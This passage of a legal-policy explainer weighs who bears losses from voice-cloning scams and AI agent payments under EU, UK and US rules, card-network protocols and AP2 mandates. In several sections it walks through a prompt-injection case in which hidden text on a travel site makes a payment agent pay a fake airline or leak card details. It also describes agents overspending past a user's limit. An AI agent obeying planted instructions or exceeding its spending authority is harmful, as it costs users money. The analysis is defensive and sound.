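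| Whether she had fallen for the same type of fraud before | An earlier loss to a fake adviser hurts her |
| For a new type of fraud, whether banks met their duties concerning fraud risks, including towards their most vulnerable customers | She is in a better position if her bank never told customers about cloned voices |
| Whether she kept her login details safe | This matters little, because she made the payment herself |
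| Any known characteristics that made her more likely to be deceived | Dementia, for example, helps her |
| Whether the bank gave clear, specific and bespoke warnings | A general email about scams does little for the bank |
| Whether she disregarded a specific, directed intervention by the bank | She is in a worse position if the bank held the payment, told her to hang up and ring its official number, and she refused |

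Courts and ombudsmen don't have to follow the list and can consider other circumstances. National law generally decides how to weigh the evidence. The recitals say that EU countries interpret gross negligence "in very different ways" and encourage the European Banking Authority to issue guidelines. Until it does, whether a customer gets back the €8,000 she lost to a scam could depend on which country she is in.

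The text also makes some allowance for how little a victim can prove. A bank can't fault her for having no recording of the call if nobody could reasonably expect her to have one.

The reference to innovation could later be used against victims. The regulation probably won't apply until late 2028, and by then a bank may argue that everyone has heard of voice cloning. But knowing that clones exist doesn't make a good one easier to recognise. Courts could avoid this problem by giving more weight to whether the customer had an easy way to check the request, and whether the bank had told her about it in time.

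The Tukowiecka case also involved a convincing copy, but of a bank's website rather than a voice. The Court of Justice didn't decide whether trusting the copy was grossly negligent. Courts hearing American companies' claims under Article 4A often don't reach that kind of question because they decide the case on the deceived employee's authority, as in *Niram*.

Recital 82 won't help the mother whose son's voice was cloned, because she usually has no right to a refund, however careful she was.

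### A refund only for AI impersonation

Lawmakers could entitle the mother to a refund through a special rule for payments induced by a cloned voice or deepfaked face. The argument for it is that someone who trusted a near-perfect copy of her son was hardly careless, and that a narrow rule would cost banks less than refunding every scam. It would also respond to the technology that has made an old precaution unreliable.

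The mother would first have to prove that the voice was AI-generated. The call usually wasn't recorded, and she can't tell afterwards whether she heard software or a man mumbling through tears. People in the experiments often couldn't tell either, even when they were listening for the difference.

Even with a recording of the call, software can misjudge whether the voice was cloned. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5% of the time. Suppose victims submit 1,000 recorded calls, 200 of them with cloned voices, and the software is equally accurate with cloned and human voices. It would recognise 189 clones, miss 11, and wrongly flag 44 of the 800 human callers. If refunds depended on these results, about 19% of them would go to people who didn't qualify, while 11 people who did would get nothing. The software's accuracy was only about 84% on a newer, widely available family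 of speech systems. Fake video is even harder to detect. Several of the detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested did little better than chance on recent fakes, although retraining one of them on new material improved its results on some generators.

Lawmakers could reverse the burden of proof and presume that the scammer used AI unless the bank proves otherwise. But the bank could hardly ever prove otherwise, because it didn't hear the call. Under the special rule, almost anyone who says that a caller sounded like a relative would then get a refund.

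The rule would also treat similar victims differently. Suppose two mothers each send £5,000 to a mule account, one after hearing an AI clone of her son's voice and the other after hearing a human actor imitate her son over a bad phone line. The receiving bank had the same chance to notice the account in both cases. Only the first mother would get a refund, even if the actor was more convincing than the clone.

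AI impersonation would also be hard to define. A scammer might read a chatbot's script in his own voice, or use software only to change his accent. Lawmakers would have to decide which of these uses counted, although neither affects what the banks could have done about the payment.

A special rule makes more sense when the claim is against the company that made the voice-cloning tool, because the victim has to connect the loss to that tool anyway. Banks can record suspected AI use for statistics without making a refund depend on it.

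### Wider refunds and a different standard of care

A refund for all impersonation would avoid most of these problems of proof. The mother would have to show that the caller pretended to be her son, and the real son could say that he never rang. It wouldn't matter how the scammer produced the voice. Britain's reimbursement rules go further and cover domestic scams of every type, up to the limit.

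Relying on the son's evidence creates a risk, because a dishonest son could make the call himself, have his mother send the money to a friend's account and then deny everything. A bank would need to check phone records and who controlled the friend's account. Cost would be a weaker objection to refunding only impersonation scams than to refunding every scam, because banks would cover fewer losses. Fake police officers, bank staff and chief executives accounted for about 11% of UK authorised push payment losses in 2025, though that figure excludes fake relatives and other impostors.

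Such a rule would still have to define which scams it covers. A romance scammer may invent a person instead of copying one, and a deepfaked celebrity who recommends an investment doesn't ask for the money himself. Lawmakers could limit the refund to victims who believed they were acting on a request from a particular real person or organisation. That would cover the cases of the son and the finance chief but leave out most investment and purchase scams.

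The third possibility is to keep the existing refund rights and change only what counts as care. A revised standard could never treat failing to recognise a copied voice or face as gross negligence. A bank could refuse a refund only if it had given the customer a specific instruction, such as to ring back on a known number, with enough time to follow it, and she had ignored it without good reason. Vulnerable customers would need an exception, as they have in Britain.

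This would cost little and make the cloned adviser case more predictable. It would change little in Britain, because the standard of caution already doesn't require customers to ring back, and banks refuse few claims on that ground.

| What happened to a customer in the EU | Refund only for AI impersonation | Refund for all impersonation | Revised standard of care only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned son on an unrecorded call | Only if she can prove AI use | Yes | No |
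| A human actor posing as her son | No | Yes | No |
| A cloned bank adviser calling from a faked bank number | Yes, under Article 59 | Yes | Yes, with less dispute about carelessness |
| A deepfaked celebrity in an investment advert | Probably, if she kept the advert | Probably not | No |

The table assumes that Article 59 applies, that the customer wasn't grossly negligent and that no bank failed in another duty. Revising the standard of care wouldn't be enough to help the mother, because she has no right to a refund. If lawmakers gave her that right, they would still have to say what care she must take. It would be fairer to expect her to follow an instruction to ring her son than to recognise his voice.

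## When an AI agent pays by mistake, beyond its authority or under attack

A customer who gives an AI agent her card details has agreed to let it make payments without approving any specific one. If the agent buys the wrong thing or pays a thief, she can argue that she never agreed to that payment, and her bank can argue that she let the agent pay. American, British and EU payment laws don't address this dispute directly, so courts will have to work from older rules about people who act for others and customers who lend out their cards.

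### Why software is not a legal agent but can bind its user

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the agent may do, if that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

Suppose a café owner tells her manager never to spend more than $400 on an order, but he orders a $1,900 coffee machine from a regular supplier. He had no actual authority to buy it. But the owner let him place orders and the supplier didn't know about the limit, so he had apparent authority and the café has to pay. The owner can claim the loss from the manager because he broke her instructions.

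An AI agent can't take the manager's place in this example. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for American retail banks, points out that the standard definition assumes the agent is a person or business that can owe duties such as loyalty and care. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that an AI agent has no legal responsibility of its own under current US law. The café owner would have nobody to claim from except perhaps the company behind the software.

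An AI agent's acts can bind its user. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two computer programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. According to the official comments, a program is a tool, and people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left courts to decide how the Act should apply to them. So if an AI agent books a $1,900 ticket on an airline's website, its user probably has a contract with the airline.

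Section 10 lets a person cancel a transaction after some errors, but it was meant for her own mistakes when dealing with someone else's software. For example, if she types 500 apples instead of five and the shop's website gives her no chance to correct it, she doesn't have to pay if she tells the shop promptly and returns the apples unused.

If her own AI agent orders the 500 apples, she would have to argue that her tool's error counts as her own. That is a fair argument given the comments on tools, but it fails if the website offered a chance to correct the order, as most do. The section also may not apply when both sides use software. In either case, she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which mainly helps a buyer when the seller had reason to know that something was wrong. A grocer might suspect a mistake in an order of 500 apples for one household, but an airline would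 have no reason to suspect one in a $1,900 fare.

### Regulation E's exception for access given to someone else

Regulation E normally requires a bank to refund a transfer from a consumer's account, including a debit card payment, if someone else made it without her actual authority. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by "a person who was furnished the access device" by the consumer, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The access device could be her card or her login.

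The official commentary applies this exception to people who exceed their instructions. If a customer lends her brother her debit card to withdraw $100 and he withdraws $600, she is "fully liable" for the $600, without the usual $50 limit. The exception lasts until she tells the bank, so telling her brother to stop isn't enough. Switching off an AI agent in its own app presumably isn't either.

The exception doesn't apply if someone got the card or code from her by fraud or robbery. A bank would therefore have to refund a customer who installed a fake travel assistant that a thief had built to collect login details. (The white paper also lists a benefit to the customer among the things that switch the exception off. It seems to have this backwards, since a transfer that benefits her isn't unauthorised in the first place.)

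Lawyers disagree about how the exception applies when a genuine AI agent goes wrong. The law firm Goodwin considers the question between customers and banks "largely settled". It says a customer who hands her credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows unless she had told the bank to stop or the bank breached its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association calls the exception's application to AI agents "unclear, at best".

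The association's doubts deserve some weight, because its members would save money if Goodwin is right. But it has its own reasons to stress the uncertainty. It suggests private network rules that would also bind developers and merchants, and it warns that AI agents may steer customers towards cryptocurrency payments, which compete with its members' cards.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "person", which Regulation E defines to include companies without mentioning software. A bank can argue that the customer gave her card details to the company that runs the AI agent, and that because this company is a person, the exception covers whatever its software does with the card.

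The customer can reply that she gave the details to software. But this argument can defeat her claim, because a transfer is unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the AI agent is merely her tool, she made the payment herself.

The customer has a better case when a thief has taken control of the agent. The thief is a person, he had no authority, and she gave him no access to her account. The bank would answer that he only persuaded the agent to pay, much as a scammer persuades an employee, and that it was the agent that had access. Goodwin cites no court decision on an AI agent, and a court could reasonably rule for either side.

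One good reason to apply the exception is that the customer chose the AI agent and decided what it could reach, while the bank may have known nothing about her instructions. Another is that without the exception, she could ask for her money back whenever she regretted a purchase. But the commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker, whose honesty a customer can judge. She has no practical way to judge whether an AI model will follow instructions hidden on a web page. The deployer can test for that and add an approval step, yet under the exception it owes her bank nothing.

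The exception is in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act itself, so regulators couldn't delete it. They could interpret it for AI agents, but the association expected no quick action from Washington.

### The credit card rule

Regulation Z limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It treats a use as unauthorised only if the person who made it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". It has no exception for access the customer gave to someone else.

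The result is often the same. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for its executives' flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held that the company had to pay. It found that the pilot had apparent authority because the fuel sellers could not tell the permitted purchases from the others.

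An AI agent with a valid card number is in much the same position as the pilot. If the user's $400 limit exists only in her conversation with the agent, neither the shop nor the card issuer can know about it. But apparent authority depends on a reasonable belief that the agent is authorized, so the result could change if they received a signed digital record of the limit, called a mandate.

The customer also can't call a payment unauthorised if she benefited from it. The white paper cites *Citibank v. Gifesman* (2001), in which a cardholder accepted $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. A Connecticut court held that he couldn't claim unauthorised use. A traveller who boards the $1,900 flight would likewise struggle to claim that the payment was unauthorised.

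Whether or not the agent had authority, Regulation Z also lets her dispute a charge for goods or services that she or her "designee" didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin worries that customers who simply dislike what an AI agent chose will claim they never accepted it, leaving the merchant with the loss. Merchants could argue that the agent was her "designee" and accepted the goods for her.

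### A $400 flight in four versions

Suppose a woman in Chicago gives an AI agent her payment details and tells it to buy a Friday flight to Denver for at most $400.

- **Wrong date.** It buys a $380 ticket for Saturday.
- **Overspending.** It buys a $1,900 ticket for Friday.
- **Prompt injection.** Hidden text on a travel site tells it to pay $390 to a fake airline. It does, and no ticket arrives.
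- **Impostor.** Her own agent does nothing. A thief's software uses her stolen details to buy a $1,900 ticket for someone else.

The table covers the case where she reports the problem at once, the airline doesn't refund her, and the bank transfer isn't a wire.

| | Debit card | Credit card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Probably the user | Probably the user; the airline if she wins a dispute (unsettled) | Probably the user | The user |
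| Overspending | Probably the user (unsettled) | Probably the user (unsettled) | Probably the user (unsettled) | The user |
| Prompt injection | The user or the bank (unsettled), unless card-network rules reverse the payment | The fake airline's payment firm, after a dispute | The user or the bank (unsettled) | The user |
| Impostor | The bank, or the airline after a chargeback | The card issuer, or the airline after a chargeback; the user pays at most $50 | The bank | The user, unless Regulation E covers her wallet (unsettled) |

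When the agent books the wrong date, it is better for the traveller to contact the airline before the bank. US airlines generally let travellers cancel within 24 hours of booking if they booked at least a week before departure, so an agent that sends her the receipt immediately may save her more than any payment rule. If she misses that deadline and paid by credit card, she can reject the ticket and dispute the charge, but the airline will have a strong argument that it delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

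Overspending matches the situation in Regulation E's commentary, except that software takes the place of the brother. If the exception applies, she bears the whole $1,900. If a court decides that it doesn't apply and that someone else made the payment, the whole $1,900 could count as unauthorised, even though she was willing to spend $400. The regulation has no obvious way to split a single payment into an authorised $400 and an unauthorised $1,500. She would also have to give up the ticket so that she didn't benefit from it.

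After the prompt injection, a credit card protects her best. She can dispute the charge because she didn't get the flight she paid for, and she doesn't have to show who authorised the payment. Her card issuer can take the $390 back from the fake airline's payment firm, which bears the loss if the thief has emptied his account. Debit card networks offer similar rights under their own rules, which the white paper says go beyond what federal law requires. A bank transfer gives her no such right, so she would have to win the argument over Regulation E.

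That argument is easier to make if the hidden text gets the agent to send her card number to the thief, who uses it himself, because then someone she never gave the card to has clearly made the payment. Her loss and her carelessness are the same in both cases, yet her refund could depend on whether the thief or the agent typed in the number.

An impostor's payment is plainly unauthorised, but it may be hard to recognise. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what an AI agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The bank may also be unable to tell her agent from an impostor. A dishonest customer whose agent overspent could take advantage of this by saying that the agent wasn't hers. She should win that claim because the bank has the burden of proof, whereas she would probably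 lose if she said that her own agent had overspent.

### Stablecoins and business payments

A user who pays from a stablecoin wallet that she controls has no bank to ask for a refund. If a company holds the coins for her, she might have a claim under Regulation E, but the law is uncertain. In 2023 a federal judge in New York let a customer's claim against the crypto platform Uphold proceed, reasoning that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act can cover cryptocurrency. The CFPB proposed a similar reading in January 2025 but withdrew it in May.

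The Consumer Bankers Association warns that AI agents looking for lower prices may choose these payment methods for their users. Suppose the fake airline offers a 2% discount for paying in stablecoins. The agent saves its user $7.80 but gives up her right to recover $390, which is a bad trade if more than one in 50 such purchases goes wrong. She may not know the agent made that choice.

Companies have less protection because Article 4A, instead of Regulation E, applies when an AI agent orders a transfer from a business account. If the company has authorized the agent to send payments, a court could treat the agent's orders as the company's own, as in *Niram*. The company would probably bear the loss even if a thief's hidden text caused the payment, as long as the bank had followed a reasonable security procedure, because the thief got in through the company's own system.

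A business can protect itself by writing the agent's limits into its agreement with the bank. If the agreement limits each wire to $50,000 for the company's protection and the bank sends $200,000, the bank may have to bear the loss. Niram's limit did not help partly because the contract described it as protection for the bank.

### When an AI agent's provider needs a payment licence

British and EU law already regulate companies that order payments from an account the customer holds with another provider. This service is called payment initiation, and many "pay by bank" buttons use it. A deployer whose AI agent orders transfers from users' bank accounts probably provides this service and needs authorisation.

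According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system that initiates payments or holds money in a wallet may need authorisation in the UK, while one that only stores card details or passes them to merchants may not. A deployer could therefore avoid needing a payment licence by using customers' cards instead of their bank accounts. If a user runs the software on her own laptop, there may be no provider to license.

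The licence matters because it comes with a duty to compensate the bank. Suppose the woman in Leeds tells a licensed provider's agent to buy a flight by bank transfer for up to £300, and hidden text makes the agent send £300 to a thief. If the payment was unauthorised, the compensation works like this.

1. She reports the payment on Monday, and her bank refunds £300 by the end of Tuesday.
2. The bank asks the provider to cover the refund. If the provider is liable, it must pay immediately.
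3. To avoid liability, the provider has to prove that, for its part of the process, the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded, and not affected by a technical breakdown or other deficiency in its service.

A provider whose software followed a stranger's hidden instructions would struggle to prove the last of these. It might say that the software worked normally and the fault lay with the web page, but guarding against such pages is arguably part of the service. Licensed providers must also carry professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee, so a small start-up is more likely to be able to pay.

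### Consent given in advance

The bank owes her that refund only if she didn't consent to the payment. UK and EU law let a customer consent in advance, and to a series of payments, in whatever form she has agreed with her bank. Neither has an equivalent of Regulation E's exception for payments made by someone the customer has given access to, so a £1,400 payment by an agent with a £300 limit looks unauthorised.

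A bank could still argue that the agent had apparent authority. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service has sometimes applied that idea to customers who let someone else use their card. If the customer gave her password to an unlicensed app, the bank could also accuse her of gross negligence for failing to keep it safe. That accusation is much weaker if the app's provider is licensed, because the law gives her the right to use licensed services.

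A payment within the limit is harder to classify. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, points out that a user who gives an AI agent £100 a month to spend hasn't specifically authorised any one transaction, so it is less clear what counts as unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators might divide authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission to act within set limits. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) goes further and finds no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

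In the prompt injection case, the woman in Leeds would say she consented to buying a flight, not to paying a thief. Her bank would say she consented to any payment up to £300. If the bank is right, she would lose her claim that the payment was unauthorised. Britain's reimbursement rules for authorised push payment scams may not help her either, because they protect customers whom a fraudster has deceived, and this fraudster deceived only her software. An ombudsman would probably try to avoid leaving her without either claim, but the rules don't clearly prevent that result.

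A customer whose agent overspends by card may have another way to get a refund under UK and EU law. She has eight weeks to ask her bank to return a payment initiated through the seller if her authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A £1,400 fare seems to qualify if she told the agent to spend £300, though the airline would argue that the agent approved the exact price.

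### Strong customer authentication

Most online payments in the UK and the EU require strong customer authentication: two separate proofs of identity, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. Each approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. If an agent tries to buy the £1,400 ticket, the customer's phone should therefore show her the price and the airline's name before any money moves.

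This would stop most overspending, but it wouldn't catch the wrong date, because the approval screen shows the payment but not what she is buying. It may not catch a prompt injection either, if the thief's account has a plausible name and the amount is about right. Once she has approved that exact payment, she will also find it harder to claim that she didn't consent to it.

Approving every purchase also removes much of the point of having an agent. Some small payments, payments to trusted payees and repeated payments of the same amount are exempt, but purchases by an agent that compares airlines often won't qualify. If a bank skips the check when the law requires it and the payment is unauthorised, the customer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. A bank that lets AI agents pay freely therefore takes on a large risk.

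Britain's variable recurring payments offer a possible compromise. The customer approves an arrangement once, with a maximum for each payment and each period, and a licensed provider can then make payments within those limits. Her bank holds the limits and can reject any payment that exceeds them, so nobody has to argue later about what she told the agent. But the customer normally chooses the payee beforehand, so the arrangement suits a weekly grocery order better than a search across 20 airlines.

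Several companies may also stand between the user and the payment. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, by the law firm Ashfords, warns that the AI provider, the wallet company and others may each describe themselves as a limited technical intermediary. The user may then find that every contract refers her to another company.

### What regulators have said

*Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce* (Daly, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller distinguished AI agents that help a buyer search from those to which a buyer delegates the purchase. He was speaking in September 2026 at Sibos, a payments industry conference in Miami. A buyer who only uses an agent to search still approves the payment herself, so most of the difficulties above don't arise. If she delegates the purchase, the agent's authority to pay has to be checked, which Waller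 said would need new methods of authentication.

Waller expects business purchases to suit delegation because they often follow set rules, such as budgets and lists of approved suppliers. He also noted that they are usually larger than consumer purchases and so need strong controls. According to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026), he asked who is liable if an AI agent makes an incorrect purchase, and said fraud detection built around human behaviour may need recalibrating. He doesn't answer the liability question in either account. The Federal Reserve couldn't settle most of that question alone, because the CFPB is responsible for most of Regulation E.

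In July 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the review calls for each AI agent to have a verifiable identity, separate from that of the person who authorised it, and recognises that the UK doesn't yet define one. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that in October the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

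The FCA published its expectations for companies on 24 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that financial firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an AI agent, what consents it has and what it is allowed to do. They should also consider whether to accept its payments, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. A company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Six days later the FCA published examples of good and poor practice and said AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

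A bank that refuses payments from AI agents may protect itself less than it expects. Some customers will let an agent log in as them, and the bank will see what looks like a human customer. It would know less about the payment than if it had accepted agents openly and asked for their limits.

The FCA's expectations don't decide who pays when an agent goes wrong, and the rules may change. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA and the Treasury are considering whether payment law needs amending for AI agents. The FCA also plans to review which activities need authorisation. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says this will happen within three to six months of the Mills Review, so by about early January 2027.

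## Records of consent and card-network rules for AI agents

Most disputes over an AI agent's card purchases will end before a court decides how the law applies to them. Banks and merchants that handle cards have agreed to the card networks' rules, which determine who keeps the money in the meantime. These rules can limit a cardholder's losses more than statute does. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major American networks have voluntarily ended cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments.

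### From complaint to chargeback

The woman in Chicago told her AI agent to buy a Friday flight to Denver for at most $400. Suppose it buys a $1,900 ticket with her credit card, the airline won't refund her, and she tells her card issuer that she never authorised the purchase.

The issuer usually credits her account while it looks into the complaint. If it accepts her complaint, it starts a chargeback for the $1,900 and gives a reason, such as fraud. The airline can then accept the loss or reply with evidence that she authorised the purchase.

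*The Next AI Frontier*, a note from the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the merchant's side bears the loss unless the merchant can show that the payment was properly authorised and authenticated. In an ordinary online sale, the airline might show that the order came from the customer's usual phone. That evidence may not exist when an AI agent places the order from a company's servers.

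Many online shops use 3-D Secure, which lets the card issuer check the buyer's identity, for example by asking her to approve the payment in her banking app. If a payment passes this check but is fraudulent, the issuer generally bears the loss instead of the merchant. This applies only to fraud, so an airline that never provides the flight can still lose a chargeback even if the issuer verified the customer's identity.

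Similar rules already cover some payments by AI agents. The agent uses a token instead of the real card number, and the network can restrict this substitute number to one agent or one purchase. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent authenticated properly and the token was correctly issued. Suresh works for Worldpay, a payment processor that represents merchants' interests.

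But the traveller's own agent bought the ticket, so her complaint isn't really about fraud. Suresh says the networks have no clear answer for a customer whose agent misunderstood her or went beyond her instructions. Without a signed record of those instructions, the result of the dispute is "a coin flip", and issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

### What each party signs

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide a record of the customer's consent. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two mandates, one for what the agent may buy and one for how it may pay. If the customer is present, she sees the final ticket and price and signs for that purchase. If she wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs an "open" mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a particular ticket.

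The second method would work like this for the Denver flight.

1. The agent turns her request into limits: one ticket to Denver, on Friday, for at most $400. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her wallet app, shows her the limits and she signs them. No AI model may run this screen.
2. The agent finds a $380 ticket, and the airline signs an offer stating the flight and the price.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own digital key. They include a hash of the airline's offer, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the flight or the price.
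4. The airline checks the ticket against her limits. Her wallet company checks the payment, and so does the card network if it is involved, before the agent gets a token. They must use ordinary fixed code for this, because a language model could make mistakes of its own.
5. The airline and its payment processor send back receipts.

| Record | Who signs it | What it can prove in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
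| Open mandates | The customer, or an AI company that the other firms trust | The limits, which agent could use them, and when they expired |
| Offer | The airline | What the airline agreed to sell, and at what price |
| Closed mandates | The agent, or the customer if she is present | That the signer accepted this offer and this payment |
| Receipts | The airline and its payment processor | Whether each of them accepted or rejected the mandate |

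The first row has a weakness if the AI company signs in place of the customer. The record then proves only that the company says she agreed, which is poor evidence in a dispute between the two.

The customer may also have trouble getting the records. AP2 lists the agent, the merchant and the payment firms as possible sources, but not the customer. It doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how a network should use them to decide a dispute.

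### Which agent placed the order

A mandate shows what the customer approved, but the airline also needs to know whether it is dealing with her agent or a thief's software. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the main systems that focus instead on identifying the agent or protecting the card details.

- **Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol** gives an agent a digital credential that issuers and acquirers can verify when they approve a payment. It helps to show that a recognised agent placed the order.
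- **Mastercard's Agent Pay** uses tokens that link a particular agent to a customer's account and to what she has authorised. It helps to show that the agent was hers.
- **The Agentic Commerce Protocol**, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, passes on only the approved information needed for the purchase. This makes it harder to steal her card number, but it is weaker evidence of what she wanted.

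These systems should help most when an impostor buys the ticket, because the thief's software wouldn't have the right credential and the airline could refuse the order. The systems also make it harder for a dishonest customer whose agent overspent to claim that the agent belonged to someone else.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

AP2 should also stop most overspending. A $1,900 ticket exceeds a $400 limit, so the wallet company should refuse to release the token. If it releases the token anyway, the records show whose check failed.

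An airline that received the limit beforehand would also find it hard to argue that the agent had apparent authority to spend $1,900. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that companies offering AI agents use protocols to tell others how far an agent's authority goes. But under AP2, each firm receives only the limits it needs to check, so the airline might see the date while only the wallet company sees the budget.

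The wrong date is harder to catch. The agent writes the limits that the customer signs, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should interpret her request. If the agent writes "Saturday" and she approves it without noticing, every signature will be valid and the airline will have good evidence against her. The first version of AP2 gives a similar example, in which an agent picks blue shoes instead of red, the user approves the order, and her signature on it is the key evidence.

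That version also included a "prompt playback", a plain-language statement of how the agent understood the request. The playback lets the customer spot a mistake, but it doesn't prove what she originally asked for. Only the conversation can prove that, and AP2 keeps users' conversations private by design.

Prompt injection can lead to a fraudulent payment even when every signature is valid. Suppose hidden text on a travel site sends the agent to a fake airline, which signs an offer for a Friday flight at $390. The agent accepts, the offer is within the customer's limits, and nobody alters it afterwards. All the checks succeed, although the flight doesn't exist. The customer could have prevented this by allowing only airlines she knew, but then the agent couldn't have bought a cheaper ticket from an airline she didn't know.

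Her signature wouldn't stop her from winning a credit card dispute over the missing flight. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), which proposes a protocol for disputes between AI agents, argues that earlier designs all wrongly treat a valid cryptographic proof as showing that the contract was satisfied. That is unfair to AP2, whose first version treats a merchant's failure to deliver as a separate problem and checks for proof of delivery. But Stone is right that a network needs more than signatures to decide who should pay.

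Some requests can't be turned into limits that software can check. AP2's first version gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. The seller has three kinds of seat that might be suitable. It can ask the user to choose, or sell the cheapest ones and risk a complaint. Asking is safer, but the seller may lose the sale if the user doesn't answer in time.

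### American Express's cover for agent mistakes

American Express has gone furthest in promising to pay when an agent makes a mistake. Fortune (2026) reported the promise on 14 April, along with a kit for developers who want to let their agents use the company's cards. The terms are in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*.

- The cover applies to US credit cards that American Express issues itself.
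- The developer must register the agent with American Express and connect it to the developer kit.
- The agent must send American Express a record of the purchase the customer wanted, which she has authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.

A successful claim covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the mistake directly caused. The published terms set no maximum amount. They exclude fraudulent claims, and American Express may refuse a claim if the customer's instructions were subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice".

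The traveller would have a strong claim for the $1,900 ticket if American Express had received her $400 limit. She would have a much weaker claim if she had asked for "the best flight on Friday" and disliked the result. If the agent had recorded "Saturday" and she had approved it, the purchase would match the record, so she would probably get nothing under this cover.

Under the terms, the cover will apply "in the future", with full conditions to follow, and American Express can change them at any time. A first product now uses the developer kit. On 4 December, Apetrei (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that cardholders keep their cards' benefits and protections when they pay through OpenAI's new wallet. That doesn't establish that the cover for agent mistakes has begun.

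It is also unclear who would ultimately bear the loss. An American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would back both the consumer and the merchant when an agent makes a mistake. Suresh objects that the promise protects the cardholder but doesn't settle how much of the loss the merchant has to absorb. If American Express refunded the traveller and then charged the $1,900 back to the airline, the airline would bear the loss.

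American Express can make such an offer more easily than its rivals because it both runs a network and issues cards. Visa and Mastercard rely on banks to issue their cards, so a similar promise would probably need those banks' agreement or a change in the network rules.

### What Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI offer

Visa and Mastercard have mostly offered ways to identify and control agents. In September, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that both had released products for managing the risks of AI agents and were working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. By late October Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026).

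None of this is a new rule about who pays. Suresh wrote in 2026 that no liability shift yet existed for agents' purchases. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards behind card payments, has set up a task force on the subject, but no new liability rule from it or the two networks had been reported by early December.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November with all three networks, avoids much of the problem by keeping the customer involved. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the customer reviews the items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what she authorised. The network supplies a token that looks to the shop like an ordinary card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one.

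OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says users keep their existing card protections for "eligible disputes", such as those over a defective item. It makes no similar statement about an item that works but was the wrong thing to buy. The user has seen and approved the order, so she would find it hard to blame the agent. American Express's new cover would seldom help her either, because the purchase would normally match what she approved.

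OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases to agents within limits on spending, category or time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). The user would then approve the limits instead of the final order, and the card network would have to decide who pays when an agent makes a bad choice within those limits.

### How often shopping agents choose badly

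AI models often make bad choices in tests. On 5 November, Visa (2026) published a benchmark in which 22 models from 12 developers each tried 15 shopping tasks three times. In each task, the customer left some needs unsaid. For example, one customer wanted a television, and the model had to find out her budget and which video formats she needed. To pass, a model had to uncover all the requirements and then either buy a suitable product or correctly decide to buy nothing.

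The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model scored 82.2% and the worst 28.9%, but Visa's announcement doesn't give scores for named models. Models succeeded on all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time, so a model that bought the right television once might well buy the wrong one the next time.

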